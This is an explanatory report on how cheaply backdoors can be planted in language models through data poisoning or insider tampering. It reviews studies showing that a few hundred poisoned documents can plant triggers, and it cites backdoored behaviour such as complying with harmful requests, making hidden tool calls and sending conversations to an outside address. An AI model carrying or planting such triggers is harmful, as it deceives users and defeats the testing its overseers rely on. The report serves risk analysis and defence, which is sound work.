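# How cheaply hidden triggers can be planted in AI models by data poisoning or insider tampering

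## What is a hidden trigger, and what does planting one cost?

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger could be a string of characters, a topic, a date or a kind of user. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. In a harmless example, a model answers English prompts in English until a certain code word appears in the text, and from then on it writes in German. The code word is the trigger and the switch to German is the payload. Someone who does not know the code word could use the model for years without ever seeing the switch.

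The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. What this requires depends on how training works and who can access the data.

### Where data enters training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a program feeds it real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The procedure itself doesn't distinguish good documents from bad ones, so the weights move towards predicting whatever text is in the data.

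The first and largest stage is pretraining, on text mostly gathered from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose makers published the data for every stage. The team mixed a training set of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, a step that can omit or repeat documents. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught the model to handle long documents.

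A pretrained model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, using different kinds of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. In preference training, it gets pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The outside data for reinforcement learning is therefore mainly tasks and scoring rules, and the rest comes from the model's own attempts. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining volume.

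Token counts understate the amount of late training, though. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer and much larger open-weight model, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors and produced over 100 million rollouts (recorded attempts at tasks). Anything planted during the pretraining of such a model would have to survive a lot of later training.

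Commercial developers publish less, but the outline is similar. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from the code-sharing site GitHub, pages collected by the company's own web crawler, licensed and private collections, AI-generated text, chats from users who allow it, and the prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. These range from web pages, which anyone can put up, to preference data, which very few people can alter.

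### Counting poison and measuring success

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted the German backdoor in practice. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training with poisoned text mixed in.

This works because English text very rarely switches to German, so the model's prediction error on the German tokens is large. Only the code word reliably predicts the switch, and training adjusts the weights until the code word makes German likely. In the rest of the data, English still follows English, so the model learns to switch only where the code word occurs.

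Souly and colleagues scored the result in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the payload appears, here the share of texts with the code word in which the model changed language. Clean accuracy is the share of texts without the code word in which the model did not change language. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for texts with a similar-looking but wrong code word. Right after poisoning, the attack success rate was close to 100% and the other two scores had not fallen, so the model had learned to respond specifically to the code word.

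Two more quantities describe how much of the training data is poisoned. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples a model trains on. The poisoning rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data. If a corpus of a million documents contains 100 poisoned ones, the count is 100 and the rate is 0.01%. If the corpus grows tenfold, the rate drops to 0.001% and the count stays at 100.

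Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If success depended on the share, attackers would have to plant more documents as training sets grew, and the largest models would be the safest, but growth gives no such protection if success depends on the number.

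### Why ordinary testing misses it

The earliest formal account already contains the difficulty. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier. The customer keeps a private set of validation images and accepts the finished model if its accuracy on them reaches some threshold. Write P(x) = 1 if an input x contains the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it does not. The dishonest trainer then needs a model that

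- reaches the threshold on the customer's validation set, and
- gives a different output from an honestly trained model whenever P(x) = 1.

These demands hardly conflict, because the trainer can choose a P that practically no validation image satisfies. Validation then tests the model almost only where P(x) = 0, so a high score is little evidence of how the model behaves on inputs that satisfy P.

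In the first experiment, on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On images with the trigger, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's intended wrong label more than 99% of the time.

Testers can try many prompts on a language model, but the number of possible prompts is far larger. If a trigger would turn up by chance in one test prompt out of a billion, a suite of a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Even if the trigger did turn up and made the model answer in German, that one answer would barely change the average score, and testers would miss it unless someone happened to read it.

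A backdoor gives users without the trigger no reason to complain, but cruder poisoning is easier to notice. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates backdoors from attacks that degrade a model's performance overall, which it notes ordinary performance metrics usually reveal. Its example of early real-world poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in under a day in 2016. Microsoft took Tay down at once because everybody could see what had happened.

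### The first backdoors

Poisoning is older than backdoors. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and the first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets.

Gu and colleagues also backdoored a detector of US street signs so that it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. This worked on more than 90% of the test images and on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office. They then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor had therefore partly survived training for a new task, though it was weaker, and planting it had required control of the whole original training process.

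Working at the same time, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add some samples. The attack made a face-recognition system identify anyone carrying the trigger as a chosen person. Around 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, or roughly 0.008%, gave a success rate above 90%. For a narrower attack, with a single image as the trigger, five samples were enough. Earlier poisoning research had often assumed control of about a fifth of the data. Chen and colleagues pointed out that one compromised member of a data-collection team could add so few samples.

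Both papers concern image classifiers, which are small by present standards and choose from a fixed list of labels. Their numbers do not carry over to language models, but the basic set-up does. The model behaves normally except when a secret condition is met, and the attacker may have very little access.

### Four different costs

A figure like 250 documents prices one part of the job. There are three other parts, and it is easy to run them together.

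An attacker must first write the poisoned documents. Anthropic, which took part in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, calls creating 250 documents trivial compared with the millions that might be needed if the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data, and that seems right. The number may depend on the behaviour the trigger sets off. Switching language and producing gibberish are simple to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples.

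The poison also has to get into the training data. The chance that text placed on a web page ends up there is its inclusion probability. In the experiments this was effectively 1, because the researchers put the documents in themselves. A real web page must first be picked up by a crawler, then pass the developer's filters and final selection. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, calls this a "spray and pray" operation, in which the attacker cannot control what survives filtering. Anthropic judges that access to the data is the attacker's main constraint, ahead of the number of documents, but the poisoning experiments did not measure this.

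Third, a backdoor that forms in pretraining has to survive all later training. Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor faded slowly when they continued training on clean text, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not put it through realistic post-training, so the 250-document result describes models at the end of pretraining, not the post-trained models that people use.

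Finally, the attacker has to escape discovery. Someone may notice the poison in the data, find the backdoor in the finished model, or trace either to a person. Anthropic thinks this somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can inspect both data and model afterwards. This helps only if the defender has a method that works without knowing the trigger.

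An attack has to clear all of these, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that poison has a 10% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of surviving once it is in, and an 80% chance of then going unnoticed. The attempt succeeds 4% of the time, however little the documents cost, though the attacker can try again. Using more poison may plant a firmer backdoor but also make it easier to catch. NIST describes a trade-off between a poisoning attack's success and its detectability, since cleaning methods work better when poison makes up a relatively large part of the data.

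The sections below follow this order, starting with how many poisoned documents and examples a backdoor needs. The section on insiders comes between those on survival and discovery.

### Outsiders and insiders

The difficulty and expense of planting a trigger depend most on who the attacker is. An outsider can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it, while an insider can alter the data, the training code or the weights. Someone who breaks into a company's systems with stolen credentials counts as an insider here, even if they don't work for the company.

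Banerjee and Aarne distinguish outsider from insider attacks mostly by training stage. Poisoning pretraining data requires no access to the company, while poisoning post-training data mostly does, because that data is largely private. Outsiders may be able to reach some post-training data, though. Some of it is public, some developers train on ratings and conversations from users, and Souly and colleagues mention that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whose staff an attacker could infiltrate.

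An insider who controls training can do much more than add documents. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* can alter the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. Banerjee and Aarne worry relatively little about crude tampering with weights because it leaves traces, such as a sudden jump in prediction error compared with the copies of the model that developers routinely save. They are more concerned about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and swaps it for the real one. They also doubt that poisoned web text is precise enough to instil a sophisticated secret loyalty, which is a planted, undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

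For an outsider, the hard part is getting poisoned data into the training set and making the trigger survive. An insider can avoid much of this difficulty but risks being identified through access records and prosecuted.

### Why the cost matters

Suppose that one model in a hundred carries a backdoor, and that a battery of tests catches one backdoor in a hundred and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.99%. If the tests caught nine backdoors in ten, the same report would lower it to about 0.1%. The fewer backdoors the tests can catch, the closer the probability stays to the prior, which is the estimate made before seeing any results. When tests have almost no chance of finding a trigger, a clean report is very weak evidence that nothing was planted, and the prior has to be based on something other than the tests. The cost of planting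 a backdoor is one of the few things about planting that people can measure.

The low cost of planting a hidden trigger removes one reason to be confident that a model doesn't have one, but it doesn't show that anyone has planted one. An attacker also needs a motive. Banerjee and Aarne expect little interest from ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen data, and consider nation-states the most likely attackers.

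The number of documents needed to plant a trigger may also be relevant to flaws that nobody planted. NIST cites a finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. If a few hundred documents can tie a strange behaviour to a rare condition on purpose, a few hundred odd documents among billions might do so by accident. How far this reasoning can support an estimate of the hidden flaws in a deployed model depends on the experimental results.

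## How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need in pretraining?

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments introduced the gibberish backdoor described below, used 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker must supply 12 million of the tokens in a 12-billion-token dataset. In a 15-trillion-token dataset, the attacker must supply 15 billion, far more than an outsider could hope to insert unnoticed.

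Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers normally train larger models on more. Their results therefore couldn't show how the effect of a fixed number of poisoned documents changes as models and datasets grow together, which Souly and colleagues tested.

### The main experiment

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 to be the best ratio for a given amount of computing. This "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio gives 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

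The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Using each count with each of the four model sizes gave 12 combinations. Training the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text gave another 12. The team trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless wherever the trigger appears, such as on a web page the model is reading. An attacker might want something worse, but gibberish has the advantage that a pretrained model can already produce it. A backdoor for answering dangerous requests would be impossible to measure at this stage, because a pretrained model will continue dangerous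 text with or without a trigger.

The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 excerpts that it had not trained on, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because by then the text was visibly incoherent. The score is an average over prompts, so unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't measure the share of prompts on which the backdoor worked.

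At every model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 or 500. When it worked, the rise in perplexity at the end of training was above 200, four times the threshold.

Anthropic's more detailed curves show that with 500 documents, all four sizes began producing gibberish at about the same point, between a quarter and half of the way through training, and the curves are hard to tell apart. With 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor first, a little before the halfway point, and the 7- and 13-billion models soon after. The 600-million model began only about three quarters of the way through and ended with the smallest rise, about 240. If clean text diluted the poison, this model should have been the easiest to backdoor, because it had by far the least clean text.

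In the same curves, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. This suggests that 100 documents were too few because the run ended at about the point where the backdoor would have started to form. The lowest number that worked was 250, but Souly and colleagues tried nothing between 100 and 250, so the true minimum may be well below that, at least for the larger models.

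### What share of the data is that?

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, the equivalent of around 300,000 words of ordinary English. The table compares this amount with the older assumption of 0.1%.

| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
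| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Extrapolation, not tested | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | 8.9 million |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the older assumption overstates the amount of poison an attacker needs by a factor of about 600. For the 15-trillion-token corpus in the last row, the factor would be about 36,000 if 250 documents were still enough. That is very uncertain, because the corpus is 58 times the largest one in the experiment and only one token in every 36 million would be poisoned.

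An attacker also might not need 250 websites to supply 250 poisoned documents. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer. Training programs cut long texts into pieces of fixed length, so one very long page can supply many training examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether one long page works as well as 250 separate ones.

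### Does clean data really make no difference?

In the main comparison, the number of parameters and the amount of clean text both grow about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest. A constant poison count could therefore mean that clean text has no effect, or that clean text weakens the poison while larger models are easier to poison, and the two effects happen to cancel. If they cancel, the result might not extrapolate to cases where model size and data grow at different rates.

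The extra runs on half and double the data help isolate the effect of clean text because they keep the model size fixed. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. A fourfold change in clean data therefore had no visible effect, but that range is small compared with the 58-fold extrapolation of interest.

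The experiments in which Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in Pythia give a wider range. During training, the program averages the prediction error over a batch of text and then adjusts the weights. Each adjustment is called a gradient step. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 pieces of text with 2,048 tokens each.

The team resumed Pythia's training from its halfway point for 300 steps and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% (roughly 300 poisoned texts) to 5% (roughly 15,000). Runs with different rates had similar attack success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned texts, even though the low-rate runs had by then trained on up to 50 times as much clean text. This is good evidence that the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the training data. However, even the lowest rate here is about 600 times the rate in the poisoned 13-billion-parameter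 model, so the experiment only covers cases where poison is plentiful.

In a further test the team started from three different points in Pythia's original training, after about 73 billion, 149 billion and 298 billion tokens, and trained on batches made up entirely of poison. All three versions switched languages reliably after four such batches. The team then had a program search for a simple formula that fitted the Pythia results, and it found

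attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

where β is the amount of poison. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in it at all. The numbers make sense if β counts fully poisoned batches: the formula then gives 0.5% with no poison, 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well within the tested range, so it is a description of these runs and a poor basis for predicting others.

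The three starting points differ in how much clean text came before the poison, so they can't show the effect of clean text between poisoned documents. A real attack would involve a lot of it. Poisoned documents were on average 48 million tokens apart in the 600-million-parameter model's training data and about a billion apart in the 13-billion-parameter model's. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would be 60 billion apart. Because the German backdoor slowly fades under clean training, a model might partly forget each poisoned document before training on the next. A gap of a billion tokens didn't noticeably weaken the attack. In my reading, the most important open question about extrapolating the result is whether a gap of 60 billion would.

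### Documents or gradient steps?

The Pythia runs also varied how the poison was spread over the batches. In some runs every batch contained poison, in others every second or every fifth batch, and the poisoned texts made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch. The spacing of the poisoned batches made little difference, but when each one contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned texts in total to learn the backdoor.

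Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. All the texts in a batch contribute to a single weight update, so 500 similar poisoned texts in one batch are mostly redundant. In separate batches, each would contribute to a different update, which would build on the earlier ones. A thousand poisoned texts fill about ten Pythia batches if they make up 10% of each batch, but only two if they make up 50%, which would explain why dense poison is less efficient.

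The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though. Four steps were enough when the batches were all poison, while the gibberish backdoor took more than a hundred documents scattered one by one. The comparison is loose because the payloads and models differ, but it suggests that the amount of poison in each step matters too. The team presents the idea as a hypothesis for others to examine. For an outsider's attack, the distinction between documents and steps hardly matters, since a few hundred documents scattered over billions of tokens will rarely land in the same batch. Each document then gets its own gradient step, so the number of documents equals the number of steps.

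### Why dilution might be weak

A crude model of learning makes the result less surprising. Suppose a program predicted text just by looking up what followed the same words in its training documents. Its prediction after the trigger would depend only on the documents that contain the trigger. If 250 documents contained it and gibberish followed in all of them, the program would predict gibberish, even if a billion documents without the trigger were added.

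Real models store everything in shared weights, so clean text can disturb what they have learned from poison. The lookup picture still explains why a rare trigger helps the attacker: no clean text contradicts the poison. It also suggests that the poison's share of the data should matter more when clean text does contradict it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes such a case, in which poisoned public comments pushed models towards preferring one named thing over another without any rare trigger. A 65-million-parameter model moved towards the poisoned answer by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when the poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens. The effect grew gradually, with no sharp threshold. But adding poison in these runs raised both the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data, so the results don't show which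 was responsible.

Percentages remain useful for measuring general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones on ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed C·ε^a, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to each model and stage of training. The damage shrinks towards zero as the rate does. If a backdoor needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, it will affect the model's overall quality less as the corpus grows.

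### Do larger models learn poison faster?

The other possible explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Researchers have long observed this for ordinary text, and it would offset any dilution.

The main earlier evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 were poisoned. Every model got the same data, so the experiment isolates the effect of model size much better than one in which the data grows with the model.

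The team tested three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about a politician, and code that has a security hole only if the prompt gives the year as 2025. After five passes through the data, they scored how far each model had adopted the unwanted behaviour and related the score to the logarithm of the model's size. The slope was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the code backdoor. Larger models learned more in all three cases, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) for the code backdoor, the only one of the three with a trigger.

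In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions appeared less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor becomes significant after every pass except the first, but this result is less convincing because it leaves out the only family that contradicts the trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the overall trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. Only the first explanation could apply to pretraining, where there is no safety training to remove.

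Older results on whether larger models are easier to poison are also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples made a 3-billion-parameter model misclassify texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that a second experiment in the paper, which tried to make models give random or repetitive answers, had less effect on the 11-billion-parameter model than on the smaller ones. Random or repetitive answers are closer to gibberish than misclassifications are.

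Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the effect of model size alone in pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same amount of poisoned data. The attack succeeded more often as model size increased. They measured this after post-training, so larger models may have learned the backdoor better, kept it better, or both.

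These experiments make it likely that model size helps the attacker, but they don't show that it helps enough to exactly offset dilution. The runs on half and double the data suggest that dilution may not have much effect.

### A case where repetition was not enough

The best evidence against the view that only the number of poisoned documents matters comes from research on memorisation, not attacks. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could recall details such as birth date or employer. In one run, 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training data of a 70-million-parameter model. The model recalled almost nothing, even after the team extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, which should have been enough if only the number of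 repetitions mattered. When the biographies made up more than 30% of the data, recall improved quickly.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and uses it for whatever reduces its prediction error most. If a fact comes up too rarely per token, learning it reduces the error too little to justify the capacity it takes up, however often it comes up in total. Larger models have more capacity, so they can learn rarer facts. In the experiments, the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact fell with model size M roughly as M^−1.15.

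From this we can predict how many times a fact must appear, though Gu, Lyu and colleagues don't do so themselves. The number is the fact's minimum frequency multiplied by the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens is proportional to M, so the required number of appearances changes as M^−1.15 × M = M^−0.15. Going from 600 million to 13 billion parameters would reduce it by only about 37%. The required number can therefore stay nearly constant even if frequency decides everything, as long as training data grows in proportion to model size.

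For a model of fixed size, however, the same theory predicts a fixed minimum frequency, so four times as much data should require four times as many poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found no such increase in their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models. A plausible reason is that a simple backdoor uses a model's capacity unusually efficiently. The rule "gibberish after the trigger" takes very little storage and improves the prediction of hundreds of tokens in each poisoned document, whereas a birth date has to be stored separately for every person and improves the prediction of only a few tokens. On this view, the limit exists but a simple backdoor is far from reaching it, while a payload that requires the model to store a lot of information might reach it.

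Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, developed a theory to explain why the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs stays nearly constant, but it doesn't fully explain this. They analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes, which is simple enough to solve exactly, and calculated how far a trigger must shift an input to work when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. If the neuron works with fixed features, the required trigger strength scales as π^−1/2. If it can adapt its features to the data, the strength scales as only π^−1/4, so poisoning a hundredth as many examples calls for a trigger about 3 times as strong, instead of 10 times. Learning features therefore makes dilution a much weaker defence, though still a defence in this model, because a trigger of fixed strength eventually fails as the poisoned fraction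 shrinks.

### How far the number carries over

Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment on models above 13 billion parameters, and the most capable models are far larger. The experiment also used at most 40 training tokens per parameter, while a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 500. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant only because larger model size makes up for the extra data, the pattern should fail first in small models trained on very large corpora.

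The payloads, gibberish and a switch to German, are so simple that they probably leave more uncertainty than the model size does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as making such attacks more plausible, not as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for leaking data.

Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue hidden tool calls. Across its 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750. The required number can apparently differ greatly from one behaviour to another, even when it is insensitive to the amount of clean data.

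A pretraining result also suggests that harder payloads need more documents. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run a malicious command, and 2,500 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens produced the payload on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. They used ten times as many documents as sufficed for gibberish, in a model of 4 billion parameters, but the 1.4% figure comes from a single run and, unlike the gibberish results, from a model that had gone through post-training. A few hundred documents is a reasonable estimate for a fixed trigger with a trivial payload. A payload that an attacker would want could easily need thousands or more, and no one has yet measured whether that number stays constant as models grow.

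## How many poisoned examples are needed in fine-tuning, and does clean data dilute them?

Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers can train many poisoned models and vary one thing at a time. They can also test payloads that would be meaningless in a model that has only been pretrained, such as answering dangerous requests that the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues tested whether the pattern behind their 250-document result also holds in fine-tuning.

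### A hundred times more clean data

Their main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. For every poisoned example (a harmful request with the trigger and a harmful answer), the training set also included one harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless instructions and answers.

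Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. In one run with 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect trigger.

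The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older commercial model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The pattern was the same, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They couldn't tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to do so on more than 80% of triggered prompts, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

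As with the Pythia runs, a program searched for a formula that fitted the results. For Llama it found

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. Unlike in the Pythia formula, the size of the dataset does appear here, but it hardly matters. To keep the success rate fixed as n grows, 0.86^β · ln n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises ln n from 6.9 to 11.5, and adding 3.4 to β cancels that. So three or four extra poisoned examples make up for 99,000 extra clean ones. As with the Pythia formula, the exact figure means little, but it gives a sense of how weak the dilution was.

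The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights, had a much larger effect. With 1,000 training examples, cutting it to one-sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples that GPT-3.5-turbo needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data cannot set the learning rate.

In the Llama experiments, the order of the training data also mattered, and poison worked best when scattered throughout. When all of it came first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. When all of it came last, 100 examples worked well but 20 did not, although 20 at the start had left some of the backdoor in place. Clean training seems to have made the model harder to poison afterwards, and the team has no good explanation for this. Poison at the end also failed when the learning rate fell steadily during training, because the last steps were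 too small to teach the model much.

### Counts for other payloads

The figure of about 100 examples comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, which used the now outdated T5 models. The trigger was a name, and the backdoor made the model label negative texts as positive when they mentioned that name. The training set covered ten classification tasks with about 500 examples each, and five of the tasks contained poisoned examples. With enough poisoned examples, models of 3 and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all negative texts containing the name on thirteen tasks that were not in the training set.

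Poisoned examples don't need to contain harmful answers to make a model produce them. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on harmful requests that contained a trigger and were answered with only a single word of agreement. After about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters almost always gave that word after the trigger, and in 60–80% of cases they went on to answer the harmful request. The number needed was about the same for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to give the word from a similar number of examples but did not go on to answer the requests.

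The trigger can also be the length of the input rather than a piece of text, as *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed. A language model must track each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so it already has information about length. With 90 poisoned examples, a model that sorted news articles by topic gave the attacker's chosen topic for 91% of inputs of the trigger length. An unpoisoned model gave that topic 25% of the time.

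A trigger based on conversation length can go off without anyone intending it, because users only have to keep talking. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to send the conversation to an outside address once it was long enough. The model produced the command to do so, with the right contents, in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those above 700.

| Work | Payload | Poisoned examples | Result |
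|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | German answers, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 | Over 80% of triggered prompts |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful answers, Llama 8B | 100 | 96% of triggered requests |
| *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | Wrong sentiment label, T5 | About 100 | Consistent mislabelling on new tasks |
| Wen and colleagues | Fixed topic label | 90 | 91%, against 25% without poison |
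| Tan and colleagues | Word of agreement | About 50 | Nearly 100%; harmful answers in 60–80% of cases on Llama, almost none on GPT-3.5-turbo |

The five numbers in the table measure different things. Some are thresholds, but the 100 for Llama is the size of one run that worked, and fewer examples might have been enough. The T5 models trained on their data ten times, so 100 poisoned examples meant 1,000 exposures, whereas Souly and colleagues and Tan and colleagues made a single pass. Changing the learning rate alone moved one of these counts from 20 to 90, more than the whole spread between the rows.

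The counts for harmful answers also leave out the matching refusals, which teach the model to stay safe without the trigger. An attacker who had to supply those too would need twice as many examples. The payloads counted here are mostly ones that a model can nearly produce already, unlike the hidden tool calls in *SilentCall*, which needed at least 750 examples. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the training data, it took about 150 examples for the word of agreement to become reliable, and the 1-billion-parameter model then answered only about 20% of triggered harmful requests.

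### Clean data that contradicts the poison

Unlike a rare trigger, a trigger based on input length can be contradicted by clean data, because ordinary data will contain inputs of that length with normal answers. Wen and colleagues deliberately added such examples. When the backdoor was meant to fire at one exact length, raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 97% to 78%. When it was meant to fire at any length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 98% to 95%.

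Clean data can dilute poison if it contains the trigger. An attacker who wants a trigger that appears in normal use, such as a common topic, needs enough poisoned examples to outweigh the clean examples that contain it.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which adding clean data had the opposite effect. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a certain first name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. Cloud and colleagues had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it starts from the same weights as the model that generated it, an effect they call subliminal learning.

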